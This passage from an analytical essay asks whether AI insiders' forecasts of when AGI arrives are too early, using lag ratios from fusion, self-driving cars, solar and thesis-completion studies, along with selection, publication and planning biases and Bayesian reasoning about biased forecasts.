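| 1972 survey of computer scientists | 50 years | about 1.1 or more | No | No | Little |
| Fusion power plants | about 20 years | at least 3 to 3.6 | Yes | Mostly | Some did |
| Fusion machines that got their funding | 5 to 17 years | 1.3 to 3 | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Molecular assembler | 20 to 31 years | at least 0.9 to 1.5 | Not until recently | No | Some did |
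| Self-driving cars, loosely defined | 2 to 5 years | 1.2 to 5 | Partly | No | Yes |
| Wilbur Wright on flight | 50 years | 0.05 | Partly | Yes | No |
| The most doubtful solar experts | 43 years or more | 0.42 or less | Yes | Yes | Little |
| AI claims that have come due | mostly under 2 years | below 1 to 3 | Partly | Often not | Mostly |

Measuring progress didn't stop people from being wrong. Physicists measured fusion closely and still expected power plants too early, while solar experts expected cheap panels too late despite having a long series of prices. What the forecasters had to gain, shown in the last column, fits the ratios better, since the lowest ratios come from people who had little to gain. The solar industry's roadmap is an exception, because it was too pessimistic even though its publishers wanted funding.

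The longest horizons also have low ratios, partly because the predicted time is the denominator. If an event happens after 20 years, a forecast of 5 years has a ratio of 4 and a forecast of 50 years has a ratio of 0.4, even if both were guesses. A discount estimated from bold forecasts therefore doesn't apply to cautious ones.

### Who joins the field

People who expect a technology soon have more reason to spend their careers on it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this makes AI experts' predicted dates too early on average, because many people who expected slow progress chose other fields.

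An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that everyone who has studied a technology makes an informed guess about the wait. The guesses centre on 40 years, and their natural logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation, or spread, of 0.7. About two thirds of the guesses then lie between 20 and 80 years. Only the most optimistic tenth join the field, and all of them expect the technology within about 16 years. The lowest tenth of a bell curve lies on average 1.755 standard deviations below the centre, so

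typical insider's guess = 40 × e^(−1.755 × 0.7) ≈ 12 years.

If 40 years turns out to be right, the typical insider's forecast will have a lag ratio of 3.4, about as bad as the early fusion forecasts, even though nobody in the example lied or reasoned badly.

The result depends heavily on how much informed people disagree:

| Spread | Two thirds of guesses | Typical insider's guess |
|---|---|---|
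| 0.3 | 30 to 54 years | 24 years |
| 0.5 | 24 to 66 years | 17 years |
| 0.7 | 20 to 80 years | 12 years |
| 1.0 | 15 to 109 years | 7 years |

Shared evidence shrinks the effect. Suppose that the people who join all see the same experimental results, which point to 40 years, and give them a weight of *w* against their original guess. Then

typical insider's guess = 40 × e^(−1.755 × 0.7 × (1 − *w*)).

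If they give the results half the weight, the typical guess rises from 12 years to 22, and at 80% it rises to 31. Selection should therefore matter less in a field where everyone can see how fast the work is going. AI Impacts similarly argues that the bias affects personal judgments more than explicit methods that others can check.

People also become AI researchers because they like the work or the pay. If the correlation between optimism and eagerness to join is only 0.5, the typical guess in the original example is again 22 years. That is 18 years below the centre, which happens to match the gap between the median dates given by AGI researchers and by other AI researchers.

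The match doesn't prove that selection caused the gap. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, asked whether the pattern of dates could distinguish between the possible causes. If AGI researchers had underestimated their task, their dates might look like those of other AI researchers with every wait cut by the same fraction. If selection were the cause, their dates would look like the early part of the other group's dates. If they had real expertise, their dates might fall in a narrower range. All three patterns roughly fit the data. AI Impacts treats the gap of about two decades as a likely upper limit on the selection effect, because most of the other plausible causes would also make AGI researchers' dates earlier.

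Companies can also select people for being right. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* team, predicted in a 2021 blog post how AI would develop over the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the post could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote the post. If the optimists in a field were right from the start, selection will have filled the field with good forecasters.

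### Which dates reach the public

Early dates are also more likely to be published. People tend to state views that they think others don't share, and AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example that "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work". Someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write a worried book than someone who expects it in a hundred, and a publisher has more reason to buy it.

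People who collect forecasts can add to the distortion. Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The MIRI collection includes Kurzweil's side of the bet as a forecast but omits Kapor's.

Some of these omissions are hard to avoid. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the rest may have no reason to. The median of all ten dates is 2050, but a researcher who read the books would find only the five earliest, whose median is in the 2020s.

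AI Impacts very roughly estimates that all this moves the median date by less than a decade. That is too little to explain why company leaders expect AGI to arrive nearly 20 years earlier than the experts on the LEAP panel do. Reporters also constantly ask company leaders for dates, so few of the leaders' views go unrecorded.

### Planning one's own project

The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, a lag ratio of 1.6. The other four still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the full group did worse. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly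 as possible, and fewer than half finished by that date.

The predictions were still informative. Students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A supervisor who knew about the bias could have made a useful schedule by adding about three weeks to each prediction.

Reminding students how earlier assignments had gone did not make their predictions more realistic. In another experiment, the bias disappeared only when students also had to describe how the earlier problems might happen again. Their predictions were then as likely to be too long as too short, but on average they were no closer to the truth.

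The same fallacy can affect large projects that need no scientific discovery. The Sydney Opera House took about 16 years instead of six, a ratio of 2.7, and the retractable roof of Montreal's Olympic stadium took 20 instead of seven, a ratio of 2.9. Both are notorious for their delays. Canada's transcontinental railway took 14 years instead of ten, a ratio of 1.4.

The planning fallacy gives more reason to discount forecasts from company leaders than forecasts from academics. A leader who predicts when AGI will arrive is usually describing a plan for their own company, whereas a university researcher is guessing when anyone will succeed.

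### Money and feedback

Sociologists who study expectations see a promise partly as a way to gather support. Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, argues that people who start a new field almost have to exaggerate, because they are competing with other fields for investors and allies. One example is xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients. A member of the British body that oversaw it recalled a prominent scientist who had raised unrealistic expectations, as if there would be "clinical trials next week". The drug company Novartis funded the research, then abruptly withdrew its money from the British firm doing it.

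The people who gain from an early predicted date are often not the ones harmed when the prediction fails. Brown and Michael (2003) point out in *A Sociology of Expectations* that entrepreneurs benefit as soon as the share price rises, while investors and patients suffer most of the harm from a failure years later. Many Icelanders bought shares in deCODE, a company that planned to find drugs using the nation's genetic records, and the shares lost more than 90% of their value.

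This research explains why a leader might exaggerate, but its evidence is mostly interviews and case histories from medicine, so we can't use it to estimate by how many years. Promising an early date can also shorten the wait, if the promise attracts money and the money speeds up the work. Fusion's planners didn't get the budgets they asked for, but AI companies have raised enormous sums.

People who forecast human-level AI get almost no feedback, which makes all these errors harder to correct. Armstrong and Sotala say experts also do best when they repeat a task often, can divide the problem into parts, and agree about what they are looking at. Predicting when human-level AI will first arrive has almost none of these features. The only clear advantage Armstrong and Sotala found was that people expect some errors.

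Lack of feedback explains why experts can stay wrong for decades, but not why their predicted dates would be too early rather than too late. It also affects some AI forecasts much more than others. Lab researchers find out every few months whether the latest model did what they expected, so they should be better at forecasting the next model than at forecasting AGI.

### Distance from the work

The explanations so far suggest trusting people less the closer they are to a technology. But the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the accuracy of nuclear missiles, found that people at a middle distance are the most certain. These people use a result without having produced it. The researchers who produced it are more cautious because they have watched their experiments go wrong. Outsiders and supporters of rival technologies are also more doubtful. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty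 trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance dips in the middle.

The self-driving car engineers fit this pattern better than their bosses do. Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, thought the wait might be three years or 30, while Elon Musk kept predicting success within the next year or two. Brown and Michael add that the same scientist may be full of doubt in the laboratory and sure of success when talking to investors. How much to trust an insider's date therefore depends on where they gave it as well as who they are.

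Some people close to AI are cautious too. In October 2025 a podcaster asked Andrej Karpathy, who had worked at OpenAI and on Tesla's self-driving software, what was holding back coding agents. "Actually making it work," he replied. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that had helped with the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, quoted this to support its own view that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as its co-authors expected.

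But closeness doesn't guarantee good judgment. Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and found that they were sometimes less able than users to see faults in their own models. Producers and users were also hard to tell apart. The same is true at AI companies, because their researchers use the models they build to do more research.

Insiders may also know things that nobody else does. Early in 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) guessed that no company had done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, a model released a year earlier. It reported "extremely wide uncertainty" about this because the companies disclose so little.

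Early access to models can't explain a disagreement of nearly 20 years. If insiders see each model six months before the public, an outsider who extends the same trend will be only about six months behind them. Private knowledge about the speed of progress could explain much more of the disagreement. Suppose an outsider thinks AGI is 20 years away at the usual pace, but an insider knows that the pace has quadrupled and will stay there. The insider should say five years. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate. If that rate lasted, the outsider's 20 years would become about ten and a half.

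### What "three years" becomes

Suppose that an insider says in December 2026 that AGI is three years away. The simplest discount is

discounted wait = 3 years × lag ratio.

The *AI 2027* team found that its numerical measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025, which gives a ratio of 1.5. This figure depends on the method. Giving every prediction equal weight, instead of every category, raises the pace to 75% or 84%, depending on the type of average. The length of coding tasks that AI could handle grew at 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on whether the results are compared with the erroneous curve the team published or the correct one.

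Other cases give very different dates:

| Comparison | Lag ratio | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | 1 | late 2029 |
| *AI 2027*, graded in early 2026 | 1.5 | mid-2031 |
| Dario Amodei's 90% of code, at Anthropic | 2.3 to 3 | late 2033 to late 2035 |
| Students' theses | 1.6 | late 2031 |
| Fusion machines that got their funding | 1.3 to 3 | late 2030 to late 2035 |
| Sergey Brin on driverless rides | 1.6 | late 2031 |
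| Simon and Newell on chess | 4 | late 2038 |
| Homi Bhabha on fusion electricity | at least 3.6 | late 2037 at the earliest |
| Elon Musk in 2015 on self-driving cars | 5 | late 2041 |
| The most doubtful solar experts | 0.42 or less | early 2028 or sooner |

The recent AI claims seem the most relevant, since they come from the same people and concern the same technology. But most were about smaller steps than AGI, and none was made long enough ago to be very late. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted AGI by 2027. Three of the essay's eight major predictions were on track, one was clearly wrong, and four were still open or too early to grade.

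The older cases have had time to fail, but many are famous because they failed. Applying past errors to a new forecast also works best with many similar cases. PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes how the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues did this by comparing predicted and actual costs across a large sample of projects. The cases here involve only about half a dozen technologies.

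Adjusting a forecast to match the past record can also overcorrect. In one of the experiments by Buehler and colleagues, students said they usually finished assignments about a day before the deadline, but they expected to finish the next one about four days before. That prediction was too optimistic, but assuming they would finish at their usual time would have been far too pessimistic.

Instead of choosing one comparison, a forecaster can give some weight to each group. Suppose that ratios like those of recent AI claims centre on 1.5 with a spread of 0.5 in natural logarithms, and that ratios like those of the older failures centre on 4 with a spread of 0.7. The insider's three years then has a 72% chance of taking no more than six in the first group and a 16% chance in the second. If *w* is the weight on recent claims,

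chance of AGI by the end of 2032 = 72% × *w* + 16% × (1 − *w*).

| Weight on recent AI claims | Chance by the end of 2032 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 80% | 61% |

These spreads are only illustrative, but two people who agreed on all the numbers could still differ by more than 30 percentage points if they disagreed about which past cases AGI resembles.

The size of the discount also depends on whether one multiplies the predicted wait or adds a fixed delay. The comparison across fields supports multiplying, because forecasts with longer horizons have missed by more. AI claims with horizons under two years have mostly missed by about a year or less so far, while the 20-year fusion forecasts missed by decades. This pattern can disappear within a single technology. Brin's five-year forecast for self-driving cars missed by about three years, while Musk's two-year forecast missed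 by about eight.

A series of forecasts offers another way to estimate the ratio before the event happens. If the predicted wait falls by less than a year for every year that passes, the date is slipping, and

implied lag ratio = years passed ÷ fall in the predicted wait.

Shutaro Takeda of Kyoto University, who also works for a fusion company, reviewed 45 publications about when fusion would arrive. In Gizmodo's *Why is fusion energy always 10 years away?*, he reports that the expected wait fell from 28.3 years to 17.8 over two decades. About 1.9 years passed for each year the wait shortened, and at that ratio the remaining 17.8 years would take about 34. But Spitzer and colleagues found that experts' estimates fell from over 50 years to about 20, which implies a ratio below 1. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, recalls from 60 years in the field that the expected wait for a reactor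 grew from ten years, when the research was ten years old, to 20 years a decade later.

Predicted dates for AGI have moved both later and earlier. The *AI 2027* team's dates got later during 2025 and slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Over six months, the later end of Demis Hassabis's range fell from five years to three, which implies a ratio of 0.25. However, that ratio measures a change in his opinion, which he could reverse.

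### What a biased forecast can prove

Evidence that insiders are biased towards early dates doesn't show that a late date is right. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI within ten years, then hears an insider say "three years". If insiders would say this 90% of the time when AGI is near and 60% of the time when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the listener should move to 39%. If they would say it 90% of the time in both cases, the statement gives no evidence either way and the listener should stay at 30%.

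The listener's estimate should fall below 30% only if insiders were more likely to say "three years" when AGI was far away than when it was close, and hardly anyone claims that. A discount can therefore bring a listener back to the view they held before hearing the insider, but not past it. A generalist who says 2047 needs separate evidence for that date, such as a measured trend or a fair sample of comparable technologies.

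Nor does a bias among insiders make outsiders accurate. Buehler and colleagues tested this by asking other students to predict when 41 of their subjects would finish an assignment. These observers saw each subject's own prediction, and many also saw how long earlier assignments had taken. They discounted heavily:

| | Average |
|---|---|
| Subjects' own predictions | 5.5 days |
| Observers' predictions | 8.5 days |
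| Actual time | 6.8 days |

The subjects' predictions were 1.3 days too early and the observers' were 1.7 days too late. The typical size of the error was 1.8 days for the subjects and 2.7 for the observers, a difference that could be due to chance. The uninvolved people were no more accurate in this experiment, although Armstrong and Sotala cite this research for the idea that managers estimate projects well when they aren't directly involved. In the forecasting tournaments, superforecasters likewise expected less AI progress than the experts did and were further from the truth.

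### Demonstrations and dependable use

The generalist's best reply is that an insider can be right about what a system will soon do and still mislead anyone who expects to use it soon. New technologies have often worked in demonstrations long before people could depend on them, as Google's self-driving cars did. This reply holds even if insiders are honest and outsiders are bad at predicting test scores.

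OpenAI's figures for its own agents show how the same thing could happen with AI. Working unaided, the agents failed at 77% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours in March 2026, and at 54% in October. If the failure rate keeps halving at that pace, about once every 14 months, then

months until the failure rate is *f* ≈ 14 × log₂(54% ÷ *f*).

If the trend from only two measurements continues, the agents would succeed at 90% of these tasks by about the middle of 2029, but would not reach 99% until 2033. An insider who said "three years" would be about right for 90%, but reaching 99% would take more than twice that long. If progress were twice as fast, the agents would reach 99% in early 2030, so the reply is weaker if insiders are right that AI is speeding up its own development.

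It is also weaker for work that people can check easily. A mathematician can throw away 99 failed proofs and keep the one that a computer has verified, which may partly explain why AI reached famous open problems decades before most researchers expected. Self-driving cars and surgeons can't discard their failures. AI research is in between. An agent can fix faulty code and run it again, but the company using it may need months and a lot of computing power to find out that it chose the wrong experiment.
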